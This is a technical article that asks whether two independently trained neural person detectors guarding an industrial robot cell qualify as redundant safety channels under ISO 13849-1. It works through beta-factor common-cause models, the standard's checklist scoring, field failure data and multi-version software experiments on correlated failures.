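# Can two neural person detectors count as redundant safety channels? Shared failures, adversarial transfer and the common-cause factor

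## Two-channel machine safety and neural person detection

A robot cell is a factory work area where an industrial robot moves fast and forcefully enough to injure anyone within reach. Fences, interlocked gates and light curtains have protected people there for decades. The robot stops when someone opens a gate or breaks a light beam. Cameras allow a more open layout. A neural network, a program trained on large numbers of labelled photographs, searches each camera image for people, and the control system stops the robot when the network detects someone too close.

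Suppose a robot cell has two cameras on opposite walls, each feeding a separate computer that runs its own person detector. Separate teams trained the two detectors, and either one can stop the robot on its own. The maker wants the design classified as Category 3 or Category 4 under ISO 13849-1, the international standard for the safety-related parts of machine control systems. In those categories, a single fault must not disable the protection. Someone has to decide whether the second detector justifies that classification.

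The fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1 came out in April 2023. The standard covers any technology, provided that the protection has to act more than once a year, as it does in a busy cell. Its software chapter contains no specific requirements for artificial intelligence, according to DGUV's *Fourth edition of EN ISO 13849-1* (2023), a guide from the German statutory accident insurers. An assessor therefore has to apply concepts that engineers developed for relays, valves and processors. *Machine safety* (Lundteigen, 2026), a Norwegian university text, explains that on 20 January 2027 the European Machinery Regulation 2023/1230 replaces the Machinery Directive, with new rules on AI and on people working alongside machines.

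### The safety function and its dangerous failures

In the third edition, ISO (2015) defined a safety function as a function of the machine whose failure can immediately raise the risk. In the cell, the safety function is to stop the robot when a person enters the protected zone, before that person can reach the robot. The designer must also specify a response time. At a walking pace of 1.6 metres per second, a person covers 0.8 metres in half a second, so a detector that reports the person half a second late may be no better than one that never does.

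A channel is one complete path, from sensor to stop command, that can perform this function alone. Here it runs from a camera through a computer to a contactor, the heavy switch that cuts power to the robot's motors. Two networks on one computer would not make two channels. Hauke, Schaefer and colleagues (2019) note in *Functional safety of machine controls* that redundant software on single-channel hardware will generally not tolerate a hardware fault.

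A dangerous failure is one that could leave the safety function unable to act. For example, a camera might freeze and keep sending its last picture of an empty floor. A broken camera cable is a safe failure if the computer responds by stopping the robot, which interrupts production but injures nobody. Failures are classified separately for each channel, so the frozen camera counts as a dangerous failure even if the other channel would still stop the robot.

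PFH is the average frequency of dangerous failure of the whole safety function, per hour. Earlier editions called it a probability, but only the name has changed. According to ISO (2023), PFH depends on factors including the system's structure, component reliability, fault detection, common-cause failure, the design process and operating conditions. Bands of PFH define the five performance levels. The right-hand column below converts the upper limit of each band into years of continuous operation.

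| Performance level | PFH (dangerous failures per hour) | Average time between dangerous failures at the upper limit |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to under 10⁻⁴ | about 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to under 10⁻⁵ | about 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to under 3 × 10⁻⁶ | about 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to under 10⁻⁶ | about 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to under 10⁻⁷ | about 1,140 years |

A low PFH is not enough to reach a level. The designer must also take measures against software errors and other design mistakes, which PFH does not measure.

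The performance level (PL) a cell needs depends on the risk. An assessor can read it from a risk graph with three inputs: how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could get out of the way. Lundteigen assigns PL d to a circular saw whose blade the operator can see and step back from. Hauke and colleagues assign PL e to a paper-cutting guillotine, where the operator works constantly at the knife and has almost no chance of escaping it. A robot cell with frequent visitors and a risk of serious injury needs either PL d or PL e. The 2023 edition makes PL e more likely for fast robots, because an assessor can now rate escape as scarcely possible solely because the hazard arises quickly.

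### Component reliability, diagnostics and categories

Hardware enters the calculation through the mean time to dangerous failure (MTTFD), the average number of years until a component of a given type fails dangerously. It is a statistical mean and guarantees nothing about one particular device. The failure rates of the parts add up along a channel. Suppose the camera has an MTTFD of 150 years, the computer 50 and the contactor 300:

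1/150 + 1/50 + 1/300 = 0.03 dangerous failures per year

The channel then has an MTTFD of about 33 years, or roughly 3.4 dangerous failures per million hours. The standard classes a channel's MTTFD as low from 3 years, medium from 10 and high from 30. It caps the value at 100 years (2,500 in Category 4) so that very reliable components cannot compensate for a weak structure. The sum includes failures of the camera, the computer and the contactor, but not cases where the network misses a person while all three work as designed.

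Diagnostic coverage is the share of dangerous failures, weighted by how often they occur, that the system's own tests detect. Coverage below 60% counts as none, from 60% as low, from 90% as medium and from 99% as high. In the cell, a monitor might check that each new frame has a new serial number, which would detect the frozen camera. Detecting a failure helps only if the robot then reaches a safe state in time.

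The two channels can also check each other, since comparing their outputs reveals when one detector reports a person and the other does not. This check works only when people enter the zone, which the 2023 edition takes into account. In DGUV's example, comparisons that happen at least once a month can earn 99% coverage, while those that happen less than once a year earn none. A cell that people enter every day easily meets the monthly threshold. However frequent the comparisons are, they cannot reveal a failure in which both detectors miss the same person, because the outputs agree.

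The categories combine structure, component reliability and diagnostics. The last column follows the simplified table that Lundteigen gives.

| Category | Structure | MTTFD of each channel | Diagnostic coverage | Highest level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | One channel | Low or medium | None | b |
| 1 | One channel of well-tried components | High | None | c |
| 2 | One channel plus test equipment | Low to high | Low or medium | d |
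| 3 | Usually two channels; a single fault does not disable the function | Low to high | Low or medium | d |
| 4 | As Category 3, and undetected faults must not add up to a loss of the function | High | High | e |

A Category 3 design can reach PL e if a more detailed calculation supports it. The categories also differ in how soon a test has to find a fault, because a two-channel system becomes dangerous if the second channel fails before the first failure is detected. Hauke and colleagues cite minimum test frequencies from the standard for electrical drives, for cases where testing would interrupt the machine's work. These are once a year for PL d in Category 3, once every three months for PL e in Category 3, and once a day for PL e in Category 4.

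The table shows why the maker added a second camera. Microprocessors and other complex electronics do not qualify as well-tried components, so a camera that relies on a computer cannot meet Category 1. A single untested detector would be Category B and could reach PL b at most. Category 2 would require either testing at least 100 times as often as the safety function is demanded, or testing at each demand, fast enough to prevent the harm. With 20 people entering per shift, the first option would require at least 2,000 tests per shift. Two channels therefore look like the more natural route to PL d or e.

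### Random and systematic failures

A random hardware failure happens when a part wears out or breaks at an unpredictable time. Across many parts of the same type, these failures occur at a stable rate, which MTTFD expresses.

A systematic failure follows deterministically from a particular cause, such as a mistake in the specification, the design or the software. ISO adds to its 2015 definition that repair without modification will usually leave the cause in place, and that an engineer can induce the failure by simulating the cause. A blown voltage regulator in one of the cell's computers is a random failure, and replacing the board fixes it. But if a detector misses a person crouching beside a pallet in poor light, a new camera of the same model will not help, and the detector will very probably miss a colleague who crouches in the same place and light. Fixing this requires a design change,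 such as retraining, a different threshold or better lamps.

By that test, most misses are systematic. Chance still affects when they occur, because nobody knows when someone will next crouch beside a pallet. An engineer could compute a miss rate from a year's log, but that rate would depend on the people and lighting in this cell as much as on the detector, so it might not hold in the neighbouring cell.

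Duplication deals well with random failures but much less well with systematic ones. Hauke and colleagues give the example of a two-channel system built on two standard controllers, where one overvoltage in the power supply can defeat both, even if the controllers differ in design. Only an additional measure against the overvoltage helps, however good each controller's failure figures are.

### How a detector misses a person

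The detector receives a camera frame as a grid of numbers, with one set of colour values for each pixel. The network processes this grid in many layers, each of which multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and passes the results on. Training sets the weights so that the last layer responds to the shapes and textures of people in the training photographs. The network outputs a list of candidate boxes, often thousands. Each box has a position, a size and a score, usually between 0 and 1, for how strongly the image content inside it resembles a person.

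Ordinary software then discards every box whose score is below a threshold. In many detectors, it also merges boxes that overlap heavily, on the assumption that they show the same person. It then calculates the floor position of each remaining box. If any position is inside the protected zone, the computer sends the stop command.

Lowering the threshold reduces misses but causes more false stops. Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and the crouching worker's best box scores 0.43. The software drops the box and the robot keeps moving. A threshold of 0.4 would have caught the worker, but it might also stop the robot several times a day for a jacket on a chair, and an operator tired of these stops will ask for the threshold to be raised again. A lower threshold also doesn't help when the network produces no box for a person, or only boxes with scores near zero.

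No hardware has failed in this miss. The lens is clean, the frame is fresh, the computer has done the arithmetic correctly, and the contactor would have opened on command. A list with no person in it is also the correct output for an empty floor, so a monitor that checks only the hardware cannot distinguish a missed person from an empty floor.

### Hard inputs, crafted inputs and transfer

The crouching worker is a naturally hard input, meaning an unmanipulated scene of a kind that detectors tend to miss. Such scenes include people who are partly hidden by a machine, in bad light or in unusual postures. All of these occur during maintenance work.

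A crafted, or adversarial, input is a scene containing a pattern optimised to make a detector fail. A computer calculates how a small change to each part of the pattern would alter the detector's score for "person", adjusts the colours to lower that score, and repeats this many times. The result can be a printed patch on a shirt that looks like abstract art but lowers the score for the wearer's box below the detection threshold.

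Transfer occurs when a pattern crafted against one detector, without access to a second, also makes the second fail. The transfer rate is the fraction of cases in which this happens. Christian Szegedy and colleagues reported the effect in image classifiers in December 2013, and Ian Goodfellow and colleagues proposed an explanation a year later. Transfer matters for the robot cell because one printed shirt might make both channels miss its wearer. How often that happens can only be established by measuring the actual pair. ISO 13849-1 offers little help with deliberate attacks because it gives no specific measures for physical or digital security and notes only that security problems can affect safety functions.

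### When a second channel helps

A second channel prevents an accident only when the first has failed, so its safety value depends on how well it performs in those cases. Suppose each detector misses one in 1,000 of the people who enter the zone. If their misses were unrelated, both would miss the same person once in a million entries. If each detector also misses half of the people the other misses, the pair misses one person in 2,000. The maker has then paid for a second camera, computer and network to get a twofold improvement instead of the thousandfold one it expected.

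The difference comes from the conditional miss share, c, which is one half in this example. Its counterpart in hardware calculations is the beta factor, β, the share of a channel's dangerous failures that also disable the other channel. Machine assessors deal with β largely through a checklist of design measures.

The categories also depend on whether faults share a cause. Hauke and colleagues explain that an assessor may disregard simultaneous faults with different causes, because they are extremely unlikely, but must treat several faults with a common cause as a single fault. If the crouching worker is a common cause, then one fault disables both channels, and the cell does not meet the central requirement of Category 3. The maker might object that "fault" in the 2015 edition means a random fault, so a miss by intact hardware falls outside the requirement. The miss would then count as a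 systematic failure, however, and the standard calls for measures to avoid and control such failures and gives no credit for merely having two channels.

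## What ISO 13849-1 credits two channels with, and on what assumptions

Redundancy credit is the lower failure rate or higher performance level (PL) assigned to a system because it has a second channel. A channel with an MTTFD of 100 years fails dangerously about 1.14 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, which is in the band for PL c if the channel is used alone and untested. Two such channels that check each other well can reach PL e, with a dangerous failure rate about 25 times lower. The real improvement depends mainly on the beta factor, β. ISO 13849-1 lets a designer who takes enough precautions from a checklist assume that β is no more than 2%, without measuring it.

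### The beta-factor model

The model first appeared in the nuclear industry in 1974. Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat, in *A Systematic Review of β-factor Models in the Quantification of Common Cause*, counted 20 versions of it. All of them start from the same simple step, which divides the dangerous failure rate of one channel, λD, into two parts:

Failures of this channel alone = (1 − β) × λD

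Failures of both channels from one cause = β × λD

If dust clogs the fans of both computers in the robot cell and both overheat on the same hot afternoon, that is a common-cause failure. A β of 2% means that two out of every 100 dangerous failures in one channel also disable the other.

When one channel fails alone, the other can still stop the robot, and the tests have time to find the fault. A common-cause failure removes both channels together, so its rate enters the PFH at full size. A rough formula for two equal channels makes the difference visible:

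PFH ≈ β × λD + (1 − DC) × [(1 − β) × λD]² × T

Here DC is the diagnostic coverage and T is the mission time, which the standard's simplified method sets at 20 years, or 175,200 hours. The second term describes two unrelated failures, one that the tests do not detect and a later one in the other channel, before the 20 years are over. The formula assumes that a detected failure stops the robot at once and that an undetected one remains until the mission time ends.

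The table applies the formula at 90% diagnostic coverage. It includes the 33-year channel from the earlier example of a camera, computer and contactor. The 60% row represents a pair that shares most of its failures.

| β | Common-cause part, MTTFD 100 years | Whole PFH | Common-cause part, MTTFD 33 years | Whole PFH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.5 × 10⁻⁸ (PL e) | 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.7 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) |
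| 10% | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) | 3.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) |
| 60% | 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 6.9 × 10⁻⁷ (PL d) | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ (PL c) |

For the 100-year channel, the common-cause failure rate alone is within the PL e limit of 10⁻⁷ if the common-cause factor is 2%. At 10% it exceeds that limit, and testing for single faults cannot lower it. At 60% it is still within PL d, but the second channel then cuts the total failure rate by less than half.

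Hauke and colleagues judge that a β of 10% or more removes almost all the benefit of redundancy, while a β of 2% or less keeps common-cause failures at a justifiable level. The table shows a larger benefit at 10%, where the pair still fails about eight times less often than one channel, but that channel is untested, which makes it a weak baseline. If tests caught 90% of a single channel's dangerous failures in time to stop the robot, the remaining 10% would amount to 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is slightly lower than the redundant pair's rate at a β of 10% and does not require a second camera.

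The result also depends on hardware reliability. Category 4 caps MTTFD at 2,500 years, which corresponds to 4.57 × 10⁻⁸ dangerous failures per hour. At that cap, even a β of 60% would give a common-cause rate of only 2.7 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, comfortably within PL e. Few cameras or computers come near 2,500 years, but the example shows a property of the model that matters for neural detectors. The calculated rate of common-cause failures falls as hardware failures become rarer, whatever else the channels have in common.

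### From a checklist to 2%

According to Hauke and colleagues, nobody can calculate β precisely for a particular control system, especially at the start of the design, when the designer needs it. ISO 13849-1 therefore provides a list of eight measures, worth 5 to 25 points each and 100 in total. A partly fulfilled measure earns no points, according to Festo's *Safety engineering guidelines*, an automation equipment manufacturer's handbook that includes the list. A design in Category 2, 3 or 4 needs at least 65 points.

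Points and β are only loosely linked. When the standard's developers drew up the bar chart from which designers read off a performance level, they equated 65 points with a β of 2%. A design with 100 points gets the same β as one with 65. A design with 60 fails rather than getting a higher β, and the designer has to add measures. Hauke and colleagues call the scheme a compromise that one can justify empirically but not scientifically. Experts chose the measures they had found most useful, and no experiment established that 65 points keep β at or below 2%.

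Physical separation is worth 15 points and diversity 20. Most engineers would name these first when asked what makes two channels independent, but a design with neither can still get exactly the required 65 points from the other six measures.

### Scoring the two-detector cell

Suppose the maker of the robot cell has done careful conventional engineering. Each channel has its own cables, power supply and surge protection, a laboratory has tested the equipment against electromagnetic interference, and the engineers have attended a course on common-cause failures. The table shows the score a fairly strict assessor might give.

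| Measure | Points | What the cell has | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separation of signal paths | 15 | Cameras on opposite walls, separate cables and computers | 15 |
| Diversity of technology, design or physical principle | 20 | Two cameras with two neural networks; open to dispute | 0 |
| Protection against overvoltage, overheating and similar overloads | 15 | Surge protection, fuses and temperature limits in each channel | 15 |
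| Well-tried components | 5 | Contactors qualify, cameras and computers do not | 0 or 5 |
| Failure analysis, with its results used in the design | 5 | Done for both channels | 5 |
| Training of designers | 5 | Course completed | 5 |
| Protection against electromagnetic interference and contamination | 25 | Tested to the relevant standards | 25 |
| Resistance to temperature, shock, vibration, humidity and similar influences | 10 | Tested to the relevant standards | 10 |
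| **Total** | **100** | | **75 or 80** |

The total has two values because assessors usually score each subsystem separately. The contactors can earn the 5 points for well-tried components and reach 80, but the cameras and computers are complex electronics and can reach only 75. A draft of the standard's second part, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2026), treats well-tried status as mainly specific to the application. Even if the same camera model had inspected bottles for ten years without trouble, that record would not show how well it protects people.

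The maker has a fair argument for diversity credit, because separate teams built and trained the two networks, and the standard's examples include components from different manufacturers. But most of the other examples involve a deeper difference, such as one programmable channel and one hard-wired channel, or one channel that responds to pressure and another that responds to temperature. Both channels in the cell depend on visible light and on networks trained on photographs. An assessor can complete the score without resolving this, because the cell passes by at least 10 points with no credit for diversity.

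No measure on the list concerns whether both networks miss the same person. The "training" measure refers to the training of engineers. The standard's examples for the environmental measure are temperature, shock, vibration and humidity, which can damage equipment or disturb its operation. Poor light is also an environmental influence on a camera, but if an assessor withheld the measure's 10 points because of the cell's dark corners, the cameras and computers would still pass with the minimum score of 65.

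The failure analysis comes closest to covering misses shared by both detectors. An analyst could enter "both detectors miss a crouching worker" as a failure mode, and the designers would then have to act on it to earn the points. An assessor would naturally raise the problem here, but the measure is worth only 5 points, and the cell would pass without them.

### What changed in 2023

The fourth edition keeps the 2%. DGUV reports that avoiding common-cause failures now has its own subsection, and that the annex with the checklist describes each measure in more detail. The assessment must account for the expected use of the machine, including foreseeable faults and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The designer should use an engineering assessment, which must be documented, to eliminate the typical causes of common-cause failure where possible or reduce their effects. DGUV mentions no change to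 the points or the threshold.

For the robot cell, the documented engineering assessment may be more useful than the score. Any experienced production manager would foresee an operator crawling under a conveyor to free a jammed part. An assessor can ask the maker to show in writing why the two detectors would not both stop detecting that operator at the same moment, but the edition does not specify what evidence would be sufficient.

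Diversity has a second benefit under this edition. The software requirements become stricter as the required performance level rises, but software in diverse channels of Category 3 or 4 may follow the requirements for one level lower. A maker who persuades the assessor that two networks are diverse could therefore claim lighter software requirements for them, even though the diversity argument makes no difference to whether the cell passes the checklist. An assessor should be reluctant to grant this relief when the networks' independence is unknown.

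Both editions are still in use. According to IBF Solutions, a firm that sells machine-safety software, the EU listed the 2023 edition in its Official Journal under the Machinery Directive on 15 May 2024. The 2015 edition keeps its presumption of conformity until 15 May 2027, which means that until then a machine built to it is legally assumed to meet the directive's requirements.

### Longer checklists

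The checklist in ISO 13849-1 is a shortened version of the one in IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems. The original, in Annex D of IEC 61508-6, has 37 questions under eight headings. The answers give a β between 0.5% and 10%, so a mediocre design gets a higher β rather than simply failing.

The method also distinguishes failures that tests detect from failures that they do not:

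Common-cause rate = β × λDU + βD × λDD

λDU is the rate of undetected dangerous failures and λDD the rate of detected ones, each with its own beta factor. Take the 100-year channel with 90% diagnostic coverage, and suppose that the checklist gives a β of 2% and a βD of 1%. The common-cause rate is then 1.3 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, a little over half of what the simpler model gives. Good diagnostics earn a reward here, because a test may find the trouble in one channel before the same cause has disabled the other. A pair of detectors that both overlook a crouching worker gives no such warning.

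The longer list is no better suited to neural networks. Govardhan Rao and colleagues note in their review that the β method quantifies hardware-related common-cause failures. Govardhan Rao (2026), in *Towards An Improved β-factor Estimation for Safety-Critical Railway Systems*, adds that its questions reflect the technology of the time when experts wrote them. A 2024 update to another part of IEC 61508 left the method unchanged, and Govardhan Rao names artificial intelligence among the technologies the method still needs to cover. The thesis also compares the method with past railway safety events, in which most common-cause failures came from operation, whereas the IEC checklist concentrates on design.

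Govardhan Rao, Castellanos-Ardila and Punnekkat (2024), in *A Proposal for Enhancing IEC 61508 Methodology for the β-Factor Estimation*, tried to bring the list up to date. They objected that the standard does not explain how its authors arrived at the value of each answer, which leaves nobody able to add a question in a principled way. Their own version has 70 questions under ten headings. Each heading receives 1, 5 or 10 susceptibility points, with 10 for the weakest protection, and β follows from the sum:

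β = (total points ÷ 100) × maximum β

The maximum β is 10% if the industry's safety culture is strong, 20% if it is moderate and 30% if it is poor. In the paper's worked example, the pressure sensors of a fictitious petrochemical plant score 56 points in a strong safety culture, so β is 5.6%. With the same equipment and a poor safety culture, β would be 16.8%, so a judgement about culture can triple the result. The paper does not test the scheme against recorded failures.

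Some of the 70 questions come close to the maker's situation, such as whether the channels use separately developed embedded software and whether separate design groups worked from separate requirements. The maker could truthfully answer yes to the first, and perhaps to both, which would lower β. Yet the two teams may have trained their networks on the same public collection of photographs. The questionnaire doesn't cover training data or how often the finished channels fail together.

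### What β looks like in the field

All of these checklists replace measurement with expert judgement. The Norwegian researchers Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015) counted failures instead. For *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, they reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations. With the plants' staff, they sorted the reported failures and looked for components of the same type that had failed from the same root cause at about the same time. They concentrated on dangerous failures that automatic monitoring had not revealed.

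| Equipment | Dangerous undetected failures | Of these, in common-cause events | Suggested β | Earlier handbook value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 68 | 12% | 5% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 23 | 20% | 5% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 20 | 15% | 7% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 19 | 15% | 7% |
| Process transmitters | 112 | 32 | 15% | 6% |

Across all equipment groups, the suggested common-cause factors ranged from 11% to 20%, two to four times the figures the industry had been using. Hauge and colleagues concluded that earlier reliability predictions for redundant systems may have been too optimistic. With their 15% for fire detectors, common-cause failures alone would contribute 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour for a pair of channels with an MTTFD of 100 years each, which rules out PL e.

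These numbers do not transfer directly to a robot cell. The equipment was exposed to salt air and tested about once a year, and the study left out logic units such as computers. The researchers also counted failures across whole populations of similar devices, including valves that did not back each other up. For certain equipment, some installations had no common-cause events and others had a great many, so an average hides large differences between installations. The study is still the best evidence here on whether 2% is a safe assumption for conventional sensors, and it gives reason to doubt that it is. Govardhan Rao believes that the IEC checklist is often too cautious, but the thesis concerns a different industry, and the Norwegian comparison was with handbook values, not checklist scores.

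Hauge and colleagues also explain common-cause failures in terms that fit neural detectors well. A root cause is the basic reason a component fails. A coupling factor is something the components share that exposes them all to that cause, such as the same location, design principle or technician. A coupling factor alone triggers no failure. For example, several flame detectors within reach of sea spray may all work until a storm comes. In the robot cell, the root cause might be a worker crouching in poor light, and the coupling factor might be that both networks were trained on too few examples of such workers. The existing checklists have many questions about cables and cabinets but none about this kind of coupling.

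The field study also counts systematic failures, such as design errors and wrong calibration, which the ISO PFH calculation leaves out. They appear in the study because a maintenance log records whatever went wrong.

### What the PFH leaves out

ISO's technical report *Safety of machinery* (March 2026) gives formulas that designers can use in place of the standard's simplified method. The results closely match the standard's tables, and both are based on Markov models. A Markov model lists the states a system can be in, such as both channels working, one failed without anyone noticing, or both failed, and assigns a constant rate to every transition between them. Hauke and colleagues explain that, to calculate the standard's values for Category 2, the German developers started from five function blocks and all 32 combinations of working and failed blocks. Their model includes common-cause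 failures as direct transitions from the fully working state to a dangerous one, at 2% of the relevant failure rates.

The technical report lets designers depart from several fixed values in the standard's simplified method by entering a mission time other than 20 years, two channels of unequal reliability, or a β other than 2%. It also sets out the assumptions that a system has to meet, three of which do not fit the misses of a neural detector.

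One of these assumptions is that the failure rate stays constant over time. A hardware fault occurs at some moment and remains until someone repairs it, whereas a detector may miss one person and correctly detect the next one ten seconds later. Its miss rate can also change between the day shift and the night shift without any change in the machine.

The model also assumes that repair is perfect and restores a component's original failure rate. This is reasonable for a broken camera, but a detector that misses crouching workers has had that fault from the start, so restoring its original condition would not fix it.

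Most importantly, ISO states that the PFH calculation covers only random hardware failures, not systematic ones, which designers must address by following the relevant requirements of ISO 13849-1. PFH is defined as the average frequency of unmet demands on the safety function. A person whom both detectors miss is an unmet demand, but the calculation leaves such events out. Hauke and colleagues accordingly describe the result as a theoretical value that can't be used to infer how often accidents will happen.

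A passing score on the checklist therefore supports only the claim that the designer has taken recognised precautions against a single physical cause disabling both sets of hardware, and provides no assurance about the networks.

### Putting misses into β

Since the technical report accepts other values of β, an assessor might measure how often the two detectors miss the same person and enter the result, because the conditional miss share, c, looks like the same kind of quantity. Suppose, as before, that each detector misses one person in 1,000, and that c is one half. Setting β to 50% for the 100-year channels gives a common-cause rate of 5.7 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within PL d.

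That figure is far too low. If 20 people enter the cell in an eight-hour shift, 2.5 people enter per hour. The pair misses one person in 2,000, so joint misses occur 1.25 × 10⁻³ times per hour, or once in 100 shifts. This is about 2,200 times the calculated rate and more than ten times the upper limit of PL a. The calculation is wrong because it multiplies the share of misses common to both detectors, which may be half, by the rate of hardware failures in the cameras, computers and contactors.

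The assessor could correct this by substituting the detector's hourly miss rate for λD. One miss per 1,000 people at 2.5 people per hour is 2.5 × 10⁻³ misses per hour, and half of that is the right answer. But the standard's other rules would then no longer fit. A channel with that miss rate would have an MTTFD of 400 hours, whereas the standard requires at least three years in Category 3 and 30 years in Category 4. At 2.5 people per hour, each detector could miss no more than one person in about 66,000 to reach even three years.

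The corrected rate also depends on the conditions under which it was measured. If twice as many people enter, the number of joint misses doubles. In the Markov models for Categories 3 and 4, by contrast, the demand rate barely affects the PFH, because a broken channel stays broken however many people walk in. The assessor would have to remeasure the rate of joint misses after any change in the lighting, the layout or the work.

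An assessor can still calculate a rate of joint misses and should want to know it. This rate belongs beside the PFH as a separate figure, with its own evidence. ISO 13849-1 sets no limit on it, even in its requirements on systematic failures.

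## Why separately trained detectors fail on the same inputs

The maker's main argument for redundancy credit is that separate teams trained the two networks. Software engineers made the same argument for N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program from one specification and a majority vote decides the output. If the teams make different mistakes, the majority outvotes each wrong output. *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), a post on the software engineering blog The Shape of Code, dates the idea to 1978. People are trying it again because language models can now write extra versions cheaply.

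### Twenty-seven versions of one program

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reported a test of this argument. Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, separately wrote the same program, which had to decide from simulated radar reflections whether to launch an interceptor missile. Each program first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests, because a shared set could have removed the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran every program on one million random cases and compared its 241 results per case with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

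Six of the 27 programs never failed, and even the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. At least two programs failed together in 1,255 cases, compared with about 126 expected from their individual failure rates if failures were independent. In two cases, eight programs failed at once. The shared faults that the researchers had analysed all involved programs from both universities, so a common teacher is an unlikely explanation.

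Pairs differed greatly in how often they failed together. Program 20, from California, failed all 323 times that program 8, from Virginia, did. Chance alone would be expected to produce less than one joint failure. Program 20 failed 936 times in all, so the joint failures made up 100% of program 8's failures but only 35% of program 20's. Of the 90 pairs with one program from each university in which each program failed at least once, 54 never failed together.

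Some of the mistakes were simple. Three points lie on a straight line if the angle between them is zero or 180 degrees, and more than one student handled only one of these cases. Two programs with this fault failed 231 and 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. Programs could also fail on the same input without sharing a mistake. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson describe seemingly unrelated faults, in different parts of different programs, that the same input triggered.

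Algirdas Avizienis, a proponent of N-version programming at the University of California, Los Angeles, and several former students had disputed the result. They blamed casual classroom programming, inadequate testing and the small size of the problem, and cited their own experiments, in which identical faults were rare. Knight and Leveson answered that their programs failed in 0.07% of cases on average, compared with 27% in one of the critics' experiments, although that experiment's test cases may have been harder. One of their participants had more than ten years of professional experience, yet the failures of his or her program coincided with those of a program by a student who had none.

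None of the rival experiments had tested whether failures coincided more often than they would by chance. A NASA-led team ran this test in *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability*, using 20 programs from four universities and a development method close to the one Avizienis recommended. The team also rejected the hypothesis that failures were independent. The critics were right that one small program cannot represent all software, but they had no data showing that better methods make failures independent.

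In the experiment, groups of three programs that decided by majority still failed about 17 times less often, on average, than single programs. *Modelling software design diversity*, a review of this research, adds that some of these groups were considerably less reliable than some of the single programs. The average benefit is therefore weak evidence of a benefit from any particular pair.

### Hard scenes and joint misses

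Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, explained mathematically how programs developed independently can still have dependent failures. Their model applies equally well to person detectors. For a scene x, a particular combination of person, posture, light and background, θ(x) is the probability that a detector misses the person, if it is picked at random from all those that competent teams might train for the robot cell. An upright worker in good light might have a θ of 0.001, and a worker crouching beside a pallet in poor light a θ of 0.5.

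Now pick two detectors at random, without letting one choice influence the other. In a given scene, the probability that both miss is

P(both miss in scene x) = θ(x) × θ(x) = θ(x)²

The probability over all scenes is the average of θ², with each scene weighted by how often it occurs in the cell. The variance of θ is the average of θ² minus the square of the average of θ, so

P(both miss) = (mean of θ)² + variance of θ

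The first term is the figure the maker would get by multiplying the two miss rates. The variance measures how much difficulty varies between scenes. It cannot be negative, so the maker's figure is either exactly right or too low. Eckhardt and Lee proved that the figure is exactly right only if θ is the same for every input, leaving aside inputs that practically never occur.

The two detectors influence each other in no way in this model. Their misses coincide because a miss by one is evidence that the scene is hard, and in a hard scene the other is more likely to miss too. Dividing the joint probability by the mean of θ gives the conditional miss share for an average pair:

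c = mean of θ + (variance of θ ÷ mean of θ)

Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard, with a θ of 0.5, and the rest are easy, with a θ of 0.001.

Mean of θ = 0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001 = 0.00599

Mean of θ² = 0.01 × 0.25 + 0.99 × 0.000001 = 0.002501

Each detector misses about one person in 167, and one person in 400 is missed by both. If the misses were independent, both would miss the same person only about once in 27,900, so joint misses are 70 times as common as independence would predict. Nearly all of them happen in the hard scenes. The table shows what three improvements would achieve.

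| Situation | One detector misses | Both miss | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 in 167 | 1 in 400 | 42% |
| Ten times fewer misses in easy scenes | 1 in 196 | 1 in 400 | 49% |
| Half as many hard scenes | 1 in 286 | 1 in 800 | 36% |
| Half the miss probability in hard scenes | 1 in 287 | 1 in 1,600 | 18% |

Retraining on ordinary scenes improves each detector's test results but barely reduces joint misses. Better lamps turn some hard scenes into easy ones and reduce joint misses in proportion to the hard scenes they remove. Improving both detectors in the hard scenes works best, because the probability of a joint miss depends on the square of θ, the probability that a detector misses a person in such a scene.

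Littlewood's *The impact of diversity upon common mode failures* applies similar reasoning to hardware. If components' failure probability varies with the operating environment, redundant components fail together more often than they would if their failures were independent. The beta factor and the conditional miss share can therefore arise in the same way, even though they measure different events.

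The model describes an average pair of detectors, so it cannot give a figure for the two in the cell. To find θ for a scene, an engineer would have to test many independently trained detectors on it. *Modelling software design diversity* concludes that assessors have to measure the dependence between versions rather than assume a value. But Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence at the extreme reliability that life-critical systems need.

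### Different development methods

Eckhardt and Lee assumed that both versions come from the same population, so that the same inputs are hard for both. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, dropped this assumption. If two teams use different methods, A and B, each method has its own difficulty function, and

P(both miss) = (mean of θA × mean of θB) + covariance of θA and θB

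The covariance is positive if scenes that are hard for A also tend to be hard for B, and negative if they tend to be easy for B. When it is negative, the pair does better than independence would predict. Suppose that 1% of scenes are hard only for A and a different 1% are hard only for B, with the same values of θ as before. Each detector still misses one person in 167, but only about one person in 91,000 is missed by both, compared with one in 27,900 under independence.

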